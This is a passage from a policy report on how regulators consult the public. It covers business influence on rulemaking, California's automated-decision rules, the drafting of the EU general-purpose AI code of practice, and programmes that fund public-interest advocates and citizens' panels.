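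Yackee and Yackee's result covers only rules that drew little attention, with about 55 comments each. Businesses may also ask for things that are easier to grant. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when comments were about substance. If companies request more small, precise edits than campaign groups do, agencies will grant a larger share of their requests even without favouring them.

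Business groups' advantage also depends on the subject. Binderkrantz, Christiansen and Pedersen (2014), in *A Privileged Position?*, studied every consultation on a Danish bill in the parliamentary year 2009/10. Business groups had more influence than others over bills that regulated business, but other groups tended to do better on public services and general regulation. Business groups may therefore have more influence over rules on how developers test their models than over rules on how a welfare office uses AI to assess claims. The study covers only one year of Danish bills, so its findings may not apply to American agency rules.

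Counting how often a final rule mentions a group is a poor way to judge a consultation, because an agency can answer a comment without being influenced by it. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they were rejecting, particularly those of well-resourced groups. Love suggests that officials want a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. This is plausible, since courts expect an answer to every significant comment and well-resourced groups can afford to sue.

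Spangher and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that agencies agreed fully with 25% of the comments they answered and partly with another 11%, which roughly fits Love's figure. Agencies also directly adopted commenters' wording 11% to 26% of the time. But these percentages cover only comments that matched a provision the agency had changed or added, so the typical comment must have a much smaller effect. Agencies may also have been planning some of those changes anyway.

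Fan and Yao (2026) provide the most sceptical evidence in *Who Gets Heeded?*. They matched 70,075 comments on EPA rules to the individual obligations in each proposal, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. Commenters addressed only 684 of 12,243 obligations, so at least 89% of the revisions EPA made were to obligations that no matched comment mentioned. Obligations that five or more people addressed changed more often (69% compared with 52%), but within any one rule the difference could be due to chance.

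This probably understates the effect of comments. Many organisations send their detailed requests as attachments. More than half of the comments EPA receives consist only of an attachment, and Fan and Yao recovered just 1,634 attachments. Even so, the White House review, lawsuits, second thoughts and private contact must account for many of the changes.

### California's rules on automated decisions

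The California Privacy Protection Agency took one set of AI rules through this process in 2024 and 2025. The draft rules set duties for businesses that use software to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. The agency published a first draft on 27 November 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and a formal proposal a year later.

In February 2025, CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, submitted written comments objecting, among other things, that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Gedye, Higginbotham and colleagues (2025) submitted *Comments of Consumer Reports* for a large consumer group the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency not to stifle the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

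In May the agency published a narrower text after what Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025) describes as broad criticism. The earlier draft had covered tools that merely "facilitated" a human decision (Hall, *California Finalizes CCPA Regulations on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2025). The new text covered only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. It also dropped the references to AI and no longer required businesses to assess risks just because they profiled people for behavioural advertising.

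Suppose an employer's software scores every job applicant, and a manager reads each file alongside the score before deciding. The draft would have covered the software because it helps with the decision. The final rule probably does not cover it, so an applicant with an unfairly low score would have no right to opt out.

People then had until 2 June, about three and a half weeks, to comment on the changes. Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman (2025) commented for Consumer Reports on 30 May, and hundreds of other comments came in. The board adopted the rules largely unchanged on 24 July, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One member said the board could always revisit anything that proved unworkable. The state approved the rules on 23 September, and the duties on automated decisions apply from January 2027, more than three years after the first draft.

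Some businesses still thought the definitions were too broad. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B*, a 141-page table of second-round comments and answers, that the definitions were within its authority and served the purposes of the privacy law. The agency did not accept everything businesses asked for, but by then they had already won the main point.

The narrowing looks like capture in one respect, because the duties shrank between drafts on points that business had raised. It could also have been a sensible correction, since a duty that covers every tool a manager consults might cost a lot and protect few people. The governor's intervention makes it even harder to tell how much the comments mattered. A well-staffed critic was still taking part at the last draft, but had less than four weeks to respond to the most important change. When a revision removes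 people from a rule's protection, the agency should contact the groups that represent them and give them longer to respond.

### Showing what changed

California's table lists each section of the rules, the comment numbers, a summary of the objection and the agency's answer, so commenters can check whether officials understood them. Danish ministries likewise send parliament reports on their consultations. Morten Jarlbæk Pedersen used these reports to study how willing ministries are to change their plans.

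Fan and Yao suggest that agencies should report on each obligation separately. Software can help find the changes, but it is bad at judging how much they matter. A program that compared wording sorted 116 heavily discussed EPA obligations into 58 with minor edits and 58 with substantive changes. When Fan and Yao read them without seeing the program's labels, they counted 15 with minor edits and 100 with substantive changes. Changing one number in a deadline barely alters the text, but it may matter a great deal to the company that has to meet it. Estimates of how often obligations disappear also differ widely. Spangher and colleagues found that 43% of proposed provisions were missing from the final rule, while Fan and Yao found under 2%. They studied different rules, but a gap this large must come mostly from how they matched proposed provisions to final ones.

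An official should therefore write this part by hand, showing the old and new wording side by side, identifying the comments that asked for the change, and explaining the reason for it and who is worse off. The California entry might read: "We no longer cover tools that only help a person decide. Businesses asked for this because the draft was too broad. Applicants scored by such tools can no longer opt out." Anyone can understand that entry and object to it, and an evaluator could later use it to compare requests with outcomes.

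## Drafting in rounds: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union published three drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI in four months, whereas California's privacy agency published one full draft of its rules and then a narrower revision. The EU drafters explained many of their changes in the text. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the consultation. The companies that the code covers also had separate meetings with the drafters, so the case shows what happens when a very open consultation runs alongside a much more exclusive one.

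### A voluntary code with a law behind it

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks. The AI Act requires all companies that develop and market them, which it calls providers, to document their models and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, normally those whose training took more than 10^25 calculations, also have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

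The Act sets out these duties in a few lines, and Article 56 makes the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, responsible for getting codes of practice written to fill in the details. The AI Office may invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The law therefore gave providers a more central role than their critics from the start.

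Signing a code is voluntary, but companies must meet the legal duties whether or not they sign. A company that refuses has to show in some other way that it complies, which is probably more work. If no adequate code was ready by August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. Harter wanted agencies to have a fallback like this when they negotiate.

### Three short rounds

In July 2024 the AI Office invited people to take part, and on 30 September it opened the plenary, the assembly of all participants. The dates below come mainly from the European Commission's page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and its notices *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

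| Stage | Date | Time for written comments | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | Closed September 2024 | | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | Not published with the draft |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | |

The three comment periods totalled 60 days, the length the American executive order recommends for a single proposal. Each draft was long and technical. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to providers of the most capable models.

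The drafters also had only three weeks to read 354 responses to the first draft and publish a second. They admitted in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that they might not have got round to parts that looked unchanged. A participant whose comment led to no visible change therefore could not tell whether the drafters had rejected it or not yet considered it.

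The number of responses fell by only 5% between the first and second drafts, which doesn't suggest that many people gave up. But the totals don't show who did, and they would be the same if ten companies replaced ten charities.

After the third round closed on 30 March, the drafters worked for another 102 days without publishing a new draft. This was longer than all the comment periods combined, and much of the argument about privileged access concerns these months.

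### Who met the drafters

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office chose the thirteen for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and for a balance of gender and geography.

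Plenary participants could attend working-group meetings and send written comments in each round. Member states' representatives met the chairs through the AI Board, and the chairs also met members of the European Parliament. Public bodies from around the world could observe. Providers could do everything other plenary participants could, and the AI Office also invited them to workshops with the chairs in every round. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out.

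*Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and the German LobbyControl, gives the most detailed account of how the drafting process worked. Both groups openly oppose corporate lobbying and some of their sources are anonymous, but the report is specific and the Commission's own page confirms that the workshops took place.

According to the report, ordinary participants had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool, where others voted on them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, although sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, and could react to speakers only with emojis. They sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The European Writers' Council asked for a list of individual participants but did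 not receive one. Its secretary general wrote down names from the screen to find possible allies.

Civil society groups asked for their own workshop and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said the organisers told the groups there that only minor changes were still possible. The AI Office had promised openness about the provider workshops, but sources said it did not send the minutes to other participants.

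The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies collected questions and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments. Microsoft had given Wavestone a partner award, Intellera belonged to a firm that works with several large providers, and the Centre's paying members included big technology companies. None of this proves that a summary was biased, and a professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Still, publishing the summaries would have been easy and would have let commenters correct them.

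### Who was in the plenary

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. This was true by headcount, as the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations and included a little over 30 companies, about 8% of the total, in its provider workshops.

It is harder to say how many participants were from industry as a whole. The Commission's page lists the kinds of participant, from providers to academics, but not the number of each. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) puts civil society at 11% of participants and industry at nearly half. But "industry" may include businesses that build products on other companies' models and want strict duties for those companies, so industry participants may not all have been on one side.

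Access to meetings probably mattered more than the number of participants. On an online question list, 300 charities can outvote one company, but in a workshop with 30 other companies, that company can explain a problem to the chairs and answer their doubts. Judging by the Commission's timeline, providers had four rounds of workshops by the end of March 2025, while civil society had one, which came late.

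### Too weak and too strict

Asked about the campaigners' report, a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and told Euronews that everyone could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own page, which describes the provider workshops as additional to the plenary. A better defence, also on that page, is that providers are the code's main addressees. The drafters did need to know whether companies could carry out the proposed tests. That justifies a meeting about feasibility, but it does not explain why critics had to wait until March for a meeting.

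The complaints grew as the text neared completion. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), published in June, said that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, a non-profit that had criticised the third draft. In July a group of members of the European Parliament complained in a letter, quoted in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews, 2025), that the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

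Nemitz and Oueslati also explain why companies had so much leverage over a code they were free to ignore. Some officials had begun to measure success by how many big companies signed, so a company could press for changes by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative told the campaigners that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". The Commission had a strong fallback, but it lost much of its value once officials seemed unwilling to use it.

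The American government also put political pressure on the Commission, sending it a letter opposing the code. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised the draft, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The drafters were independent, but they would have known about the pressure and the promise.

Industry, meanwhile, thought the code was too strict. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Trade associations said the third draft had serious problems with copyright, transparency and outside risk assessments, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* (2025). The Computer & Communications Industry Association said the final text was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, but agreed that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures.

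A good test of whether the drafters struck a fair balance is to follow particular provisions through the drafts and compare the changes with what people had asked for. Complaints from both sides do not show that the balance was fair, because companies have good reason to call any rule too strict and campaigners have good reason to call any compromise a surrender.

### Two provisions, draft by draft

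The table tracks the list of risks that providers of the most capable models must assess and the duty to let outsiders test a model before release.

| Text | Risks on the compulsory list | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Six, including large-scale illegal discrimination | "Sufficient" independent testing, with no detailed exceptions |
| Second draft | Five, still including discrimination | Only if the provider cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise |
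| Third draft | Four, without discrimination | For every systemic risk the provider identifies, from November 2025, with exceptions |
| Final text | The same four, with a duty to consider others | For every such risk, with exceptions and no delay |

#### Discrimination

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Providers could choose to add others, such as mass violations of privacy. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, objected that the list favoured theoretical safety risks over documented harms to fundamental rights.

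The second draft moved slightly in CDT's direction. It kept discrimination as a listed risk and merged automated AI research into loss of oversight. It also added a lower tier of risks that providers had to consider, including privacy violations, sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent.

Google and Microsoft each sent member states a confidential paper asking for large-scale, illegal discrimination to be moved down to the new, weaker tier of risks. Campaigners who saw the papers say the wording was identical. The third draft made the change and renamed the tier "other types of risks for potential consideration", which made it sound more optional.

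The chairs explained that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most capable models. They said some of the omitted risks were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt with them better. This argument is reasonable, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", and fairly simple software can discriminate. But the chairs had stated the same criterion in the second draft, 12 weeks earlier, and had still included discrimination. The Act had not changed in the meantime, so they had either reconsidered the question themselves or been persuaded by others.

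A group of civil society organisations and academics protested to Virkkunen that month in a letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), which answered the drafters' arguments one at a time:

- The drafters had built on safety frameworks that many companies already used, to make compliance easy. The letter replied that all but one of the frameworks they had cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights or child sexual abuse material.
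- Another argument was that harms to rights appear in finished products, so the companies that make the products should deal with them. The letter answered that these harms also depend on how the provider trains and adjusts the model.
- The drafters read the Act as limiting systemic risks to those that come from advanced capabilities. The letter noted that the legislators who had negotiated the Act rejected this reading, and that the Act also refers to a model's reach and its effects on fundamental rights.

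I would not expect a court to find the last point easy, since the definition contains both phrases.

The reply about training is stronger because a provider can test its model for bias before anyone builds a product on it, regardless of what the product's maker has to do later.

The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) gave the critics part of what they wanted. Discrimination stayed off the compulsory list, but providers now have to list possible risks from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic. The examples they must draw on include discrimination, privacy and child abuse images. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

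Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool for ranking job applicants on a large provider's model. Under the second draft, the provider would have had to assess the model for large-scale discrimination. Under the final text, the provider has to consider that risk but may decide it isn't specific to advanced models and leave the risk to the recruitment firm. A similar gap opened in California's rules.

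#### Outside testing

The first draft committed providers to "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, possibly by the AI Office itself. The drafters also asked when such testing might be unnecessary, and they reported the answers in the second draft. Providers said that there were too few qualified testers, that the work could be pointless and onerous, and that the duty might become a system of official approval before release. Others wanted outside testing to be compulsory.

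The second draft leaned towards providers. They could skip outside testers if they had the expertise to assess a model themselves and could show that it added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. They could also disagree with a tester's conclusions, as long as they said so in their report to the AI Office.

The third draft went the other way and required outside assessment of every systemic risk a provider identified, unless the model was derived from a safe one or was at least as safe as a comparable model already on the market. It also spelled out how to judge that. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that thought the draft as a whole "considerably diluted", welcomed the change because providers would find it harder to exempt themselves. Providers got some concessions in return, including a delay until November 2025 and the right to turn down testers who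 would not protect trade secrets.

An industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), then asked the drafters to make all outside assessment optional and to take harmful manipulation off the compulsory list. The final text made neither change. It even dropped the delay and suggests giving testers at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

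The same paper had more success on other points. It asked the drafters to delete a requirement that providers submit an assessment for each new model, often before they had finished training it. The final text has no such measure. Harmful manipulation stayed on the list, but the drafters removed a sentence that presumed the risk existed unless a provider could rule it out beyond reasonable doubt.

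The duty to use outside testers also has two large exceptions. A provider can skip them if its model is about as safe as an older one, which it judges partly from its own quick benchmark tests. It can also skip them if it looks for qualified testers and fails to appoint any, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company that attached unattractive terms to its call could easily end up with no testers.

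The two provisions also interact. Outside evaluators test only for the systemic risks the provider has identified, so if the provider decides that discrimination is not one of them, the code does not require an independent check for it.

### What the comparison can prove

The changes on discrimination fit the capture account fairly well. Two companies asked for a weaker duty, and the next draft weakened it as they had asked. The changes on outside testing fit the legitimacy account better. The drafters strengthened that duty between the second draft and the final text, even though the providers opposed it and had the most meetings. A single verdict on the whole code would hide this difference.

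The comparison does not prove that the companies caused the change on discrimination. The drafters might have found the argument about other laws convincing regardless of who made it, or might have been reacting to the political mood. To count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the change must also have harmed the public, which depends on how well those other laws protect people from biased models. The campaigners' evidence does establish that companies wanted the change and worked for it, and such proof of intent is rare.

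The choice of requests also matters. Campaigners naturally report the industry requests that succeeded, while industry reports those that failed. By its own count, ACM Europe TPC, the European policy committee of an association of computing professionals, got eight of its 12 recommendations on the first draft into the second. It is not one of the companies the code regulates, so a high success rate is not by itself a sign of capture. A proper test would sort all 690 responses to the first two drafts by sender and request, then check each request against the next version. It would also need the papers that companies sent to member states, which a log of the chairs' meetings would not include.

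Even then, there is no draft from before the providers' involvement, because the first one came after 427 written submissions and a provider workshop. Research on EPA's air rules had the same difficulty.

Finally, the drafters did not explain the last changes to the risk list and outside testing, which nobody could comment on. The second and third drafts have notes after many provisions recording what changed and often who had asked for it, and much of this comparison depends on them. The final chapter has no such notes on either subject.

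### Who signed, and what followed

By early August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had signed and Google had promised to, while Meta had not, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The European Commission's public list of signatories (2025), as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, also includes Microsoft, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

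xAI's choice suggests that the safety duties were not the hardest part to accept. An insider told the campaigners that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The drafters had already softened the copyright chapter a good deal. In the first draft, providers had to carry out due diligence on datasets they got from others, but by the third they only had to make reasonable efforts to get adequate information about them.

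Meta's chief lobbyist announced in February 2025, before the third draft, that the company would not sign the code, and later concessions did not change that decision. Drafters who weaken a text to win over a particular company should first find out whether it would sign any version.

Chatham House, a London think tank, defends the code by arguing that it clarified the law and that most of the big companies signed it despite their complaints. It also calls the process transparent and inclusive, and suggests that other governments can learn from both its successes and its mistakes. The points about the law and the signatures seem right, but "transparent and inclusive" is too generous, given what happened to the provider workshops' minutes and the final draft. Chatham House itself suggests that the AI Office publish a report on which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by powerful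 companies.

Signatures are limited evidence that participants accepted the code. Google said it would sign while warning that the EU's rules could slow down AI in Europe, so a signature may mean only that the code is the easiest way to comply. Signatures also don't measure acceptance among the several hundred participants who could not sign. Reporters Without Borders walked out, and others stayed mainly because they feared the text would be weaker without them. A survey like the one Kerwin and Langbein ran with EPA's negotiators would show whether the rest thought their time was well spent.

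Enforcement should eventually show whether the code works. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models or order recalls were due to start only on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Four months is too short to tell whether signatories comply better than Meta does. Much of the evidence will also be confidential, because the Act protects what companies send to the AI Office. For now, outsiders have to rely on what companies publish. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (November 2025) compared the practices of eight developers with the code's requirements for outside testing. The eight included Meta and three Chinese companies, so the code is already being used to assess companies that have not signed it.

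### Running the next code

The Commission has since used the same basic design for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, with an open call for participants, independent chairs and successive drafts. The main difference is that one working group deals with companies whose systems generate the content and the other with organisations that publish it, whereas the earlier code divided its groups by topic. This could help if it brings in publishers and broadcasters who have their own reasons for wanting reliable marking from the AI companies. The new grouping does not settle who gets private workshops or sees the last draft, which were the subjects of the main complaints about the earlier code.

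An official who drafts in rounds could fix most of those problems with little effort. Whenever providers get a workshop, a group of well-informed critics should get one in the same week, starting before the first draft. The minutes of both workshops should go to everyone, with the same exceptions for trade secrets and security details that apply to other notes of private contact.

The last draft needs the most care. The final text came out about ten weeks after the 2 May deadline, so giving everyone two more weeks to read the last draft would have made little difference to the timetable. Participants could limit their comments to changes since the previous draft, using notes like those in the second and third drafts. No company should see the last draft before the others do.

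## Representing the wider public and future people

The critics of the EU code could take part because somebody already paid their salaries. Most people affected by an AI rule have nobody to speak for them, since each has too little at stake to organise, and people not yet born cannot organise at all. An agency that wants their interests represented can pay groups to take part, give a permanent advocate a seat, choose ordinary people by lot, or set up an office for future generations. Governments have tried all of these, and the payments are the best documented.

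### Paying groups to take part

In 1975 Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, explicit power to pay people to take part in its rulemakings. No major federal regulator had held such a power before, and the FTC had not asked for it. The fullest account is Boyer's *Funding Public Participation in Agency Proceedings* (1981). Applicants had to represent an interest that mattered to a fair decision and would otherwise go unheard, and they had to be unable to afford the cost themselves. The FTC agreed to pay for specific work, such as a survey, an expert witness or a lawyer to question industry's witnesses, and sometimes paid part of the cost in advance.

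By January 1979 the FTC had committed about $1.8 million to fund groups taking part in 17 proceedings, on subjects from funerals to used cars. About 45% went on lawyers and related costs. This seems to have been useful, because the FTC's own lawyers were generally younger and less experienced than industry's, and the funded groups' lawyers often asked questions that the staff had not fully explored. Witnesses for and against a rule faced roughly equal amounts of questioning.

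The money had less effect on who testified. Consumers and their groups supplied 18% of the witnesses in the seven proceedings Boyer studied closely, and industry still filed 104 of the 107 motions before the hearings. *Public Participation in Rulemaking by the Federal Trade Commission* (1981) reports a telephone survey of 46 recipients, the vast majority of whom said they could take part only because of the funding. Recipients had an obvious reason to say so, but small groups could hardly have paid for months of hearings themselves.

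Senators complained that the FTC was paying a few favoured groups to agree with it. Eight groups did receive about 65% of the money. *Kept Critics* (1981), a hostile article in Reason magazine, reports that supporters of more regulation got 95% of the funds distributed between November 1978 and May 1979.

The 95% is less damning than it sounds. Companies could already pay to oppose a rule, so money for people who could not pay was always likely to go mostly to the rule's supporters. The groups' disagreements with the FTC are more useful evidence. In the funeral and hearing-aid proceedings, new staff took over after the hearings and recommended much weaker rules than the funded groups wanted.

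The funded groups also fought each other. One proposed rule would have removed bans on advertising the price of eyeglasses. San Francisco Consumer Action studied Arizona, which already allowed such advertising, found very little price competition, and warned that the rule might do no good. Two other groups attacked the study and its author so fiercely that San Francisco Consumer Action softened its position and later signed joint comments in favour of the rule. The money had not made these groups obedient to the FTC, but they still had trouble accepting an awkward finding from a group that was supposed to be on their side.

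The programme had weaknesses. The bureau that wrote the proposed rules also decided who got the money, and often only its staff knew whether an applicant's evidence would be new. The test of financial need hardly mattered, as the FTC seems to have rejected only two applicants for being able to pay. It gave nearly $30,000 to a league of mobile-home owners with a budget of over half a million dollars. The programme was also expensive to run. GAO's *Fiscal Controls in the Federal Trade Commission's Public Participation Program* (1979) put that year's administrative cost at about $93,000, when the FTC expected to commit at most $375,000 to participants.

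In 1980 Congress limited each group to $75,000 per rulemaking and $50,000 a year, and reserved a quarter of the money for small businesses and others the rules would regulate. Boyer expected the limits to raise costs, because more groups would each have to learn the same enormous record. Congress repealed the funding power in 1994.

Boyer concluded that the FTC had been asked to pursue two incompatible goals, getting better evidence and hearing from ordinary people. Continuing to pay the few groups with experience made sense for the first goal but not the second. He could not tell whether the funded groups had changed the final rules, partly because only one of the seven proceedings he studied had produced a final decision.

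### California's bill for advocacy

California has been paying groups to argue about electricity, gas, water and telephone rates since the early 1980s. According to the California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013), a group gives notice early in a case that it intends to claim payment, and pays its own way until the case ends. It then has 60 days to submit a bill with time logs, and must show financial hardship and a "substantial contribution". The commission can pay even for an argument that it rejected, if it found the argument useful.

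Utilities generally pay the awards and recover the money from their customers. This avoids free riding, because every customer contributes a tiny amount whether or not they have heard of the case.

Between 2008 and 2012, groups claimed $30.4 million and received $25.5 million, or 84%. The commission reduced most claims but rejected only six outright. Ten groups received 84% of the money, and about half went to one of them, The Utility Reform Network (TURN). TURN got 94% of what it asked for, while groups outside the top ten got 67%. TURN may do better work, or it may be better at preparing claims. Sforza's *Ratepayers Spend Millions to Save Billions on Utilities* reports that TURN received $24.8 million of the $26.4 million it requested between 2020 and early 2024, about the same rate.

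The main problem is delay. The law gives the commission 75 days to decide a claim, and it met that deadline for 6% of claims. Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues interviewed people who use such programmes for *Powering Participation* (2026). One organisation calculated that it waited about 30 months from the opening of a case to payment. Others borrowed at 9–10% interest while they waited, and one group brought its banker to meet a commissioner.

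Two of the report's four writers work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which claims money from the programme itself. Their complaint is nonetheless easy to check. A list that the CPUC published in December 2025 shows a claim the Fund had filed in January 2023 only then reaching the commission's agenda. (CPUC is the California Public Utilities Commission.)

Other programmes have changed when and why they pay.

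| Programme | When it pays | Total | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1975 to January 1979 | For work agreed beforehand, with some advances | $1.8 million | Eight groups got about 65% |
| California utilities, 2008–2012 | After the case, for a substantial contribution | $25.5 million | Ten groups got 84% |
| Michigan utilities, 2024 | As costs arise, with 15% held back for a final report | $2.1 million | Five groups got all of it |
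| Illinois utilities, 2025 | After the case, if the commission adopted the group's advice | $0.5 million | Seven successful claims |

Michigan solved the problem of delay, but its money still went to only five groups. Illinois discouraged almost everyone by paying only for advice the commission adopted, which gave groups a reason to recommend whatever the commission already seemed likely to do. The Illinois fund ended 2025 with more than $6 million unspent. Since June 2026, the state has paid groups unless the commission finds their participation immaterial.

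The savings that supporters quote should be interpreted with some care. California's commission credited one group with saving customers an estimated $354 million in a case for which it received $784,000. Even if the true saving were a hundredth of that, it would have exceeded the payment. But Michigan's figures list the same $124 million saving from one rate case under two groups, so adding up a programme's savings can count some of them twice.

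The benefit of a rate case also appears on a bill, while the benefit of a better definition of an AI incident is hard to price. An AI agency that pays groups should therefore follow California in not requiring them to win, and Michigan in paying as costs arise. It could also reserve some money for first-time applicants and help them with the procedure, since funding alone seems to attract groups that already know how to apply.

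### A permanent advocate

Payment for a single case leaves nobody watching between cases. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a more permanent arrangement in *Tripartism* (1991). They argue that a regulator and a company that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, so that the company complies without resisting and the regulator forgives honest mistakes. But the same familiarity makes capture and corruption easier, and the usual protections, such as rotating staff and limiting their discretion, make cooperation harder too.

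Their solution is to bring in a public-interest group as a third party. The group sees the same information as the regulator, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and can sue the company if the regulator will not. A company then gains much less by winning over an official, because it must also win over the group. Other groups can compete for the seat, which gives the holder a reason not to become too friendly with the company.

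Ayres and Braithwaite also conclude that some capture is desirable, though they use the word more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. Suppose an inspector overlooks a late form because the company has agreed to fix a dangerous machine. The inspector has been lenient, but workers are safer. A group that sued over every late form would end such bargains.

The critical essay *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that the two underestimate the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence, so giving them regulatory powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare. This worry is fair because a group answers to its members and donors, who may care much more about one risk than the public does. Competition for the seat would help only if several groups could do the job, and California's records suggest there may be very few.

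Consumer Watchdog received nearly all of the money that California's insurance regulator paid to outside participants in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026). The group's founder wrote the ballot measure that created the payments. An insurers' association quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2026) calls the arrangement a monopoly that rewards delay. The association's members would presumably prefer to face no opponent, but a programme that pays nearly all its money to one group is easy to attack. The state's insurance commissioner has proposed defining a "substantial contribution" more clearly and making the programme more transparent.

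A government can instead employ the advocate directly. California's utilities commission contains a division whose only job is to argue for customers. The governor appoints its director. In 2012 the division had 137 authorised posts and took part in 176 proceedings. Texas has a separate state office that represents consumers in insurance matters. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which American states use to coordinate their insurance rules, funds consumer representatives to attend its meetings. In a chapter of the volume edited by Carpenter and Moss, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz treats insurance as evidence that such arrangements can help prevent capture.

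A public office has steadier funding than a charity, but it tends to represent an average customer. The law requires California's division to seek the lowest rates consistent with safe and reliable service. Households about to lose their electricity may want something different, and Westbrook and colleagues heard that these households often go unrepresented even where groups can claim payment.

Consumer advocates take part in setting European technical standards but have little power. The EU helps fund ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, and similar bodies for workers, the environment and small businesses. ANEC can join technical committees and comment on drafts, including those for the AI Act, but national standards bodies cast the votes. Its small staff also has to cover products from toys to household appliances, while large companies can send their own engineers to the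 same committees.

In AI regulation, access to confidential files may help a public advocate more than a vote would. If developers have to report incidents to an agency, the public will probably never see most of the reports. An advocate who could read them under a duty of secrecy would notice if a company kept describing serious failures as minor. A law would have to grant this access explicitly, because developers would otherwise object that the agency was disclosing their trade secrets.

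### Choosing people by lot

A citizens' panel is meant to find out what the public would want if it knew more, which even a good advocate has to guess. Organisers invite a large random sample, then choose among the volunteers so that the panel resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Members hear from experts who disagree, discuss the question in small groups and write recommendations. A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, uses a larger sample and measures how opinions change by asking participants the same questions before and after the discussion. It does not require them to agree.

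The best example on a technical subject comes from Texas, where electricity companies held eight deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998, when they had to consult customers about their long-term plans. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% before deliberation to 84% after. The companies put more renewable power into their plans, and in 1999 a state law required new renewable capacity. Saying you would pay more is easier than paying it, but the results clearly reached people who were about to make a decision.

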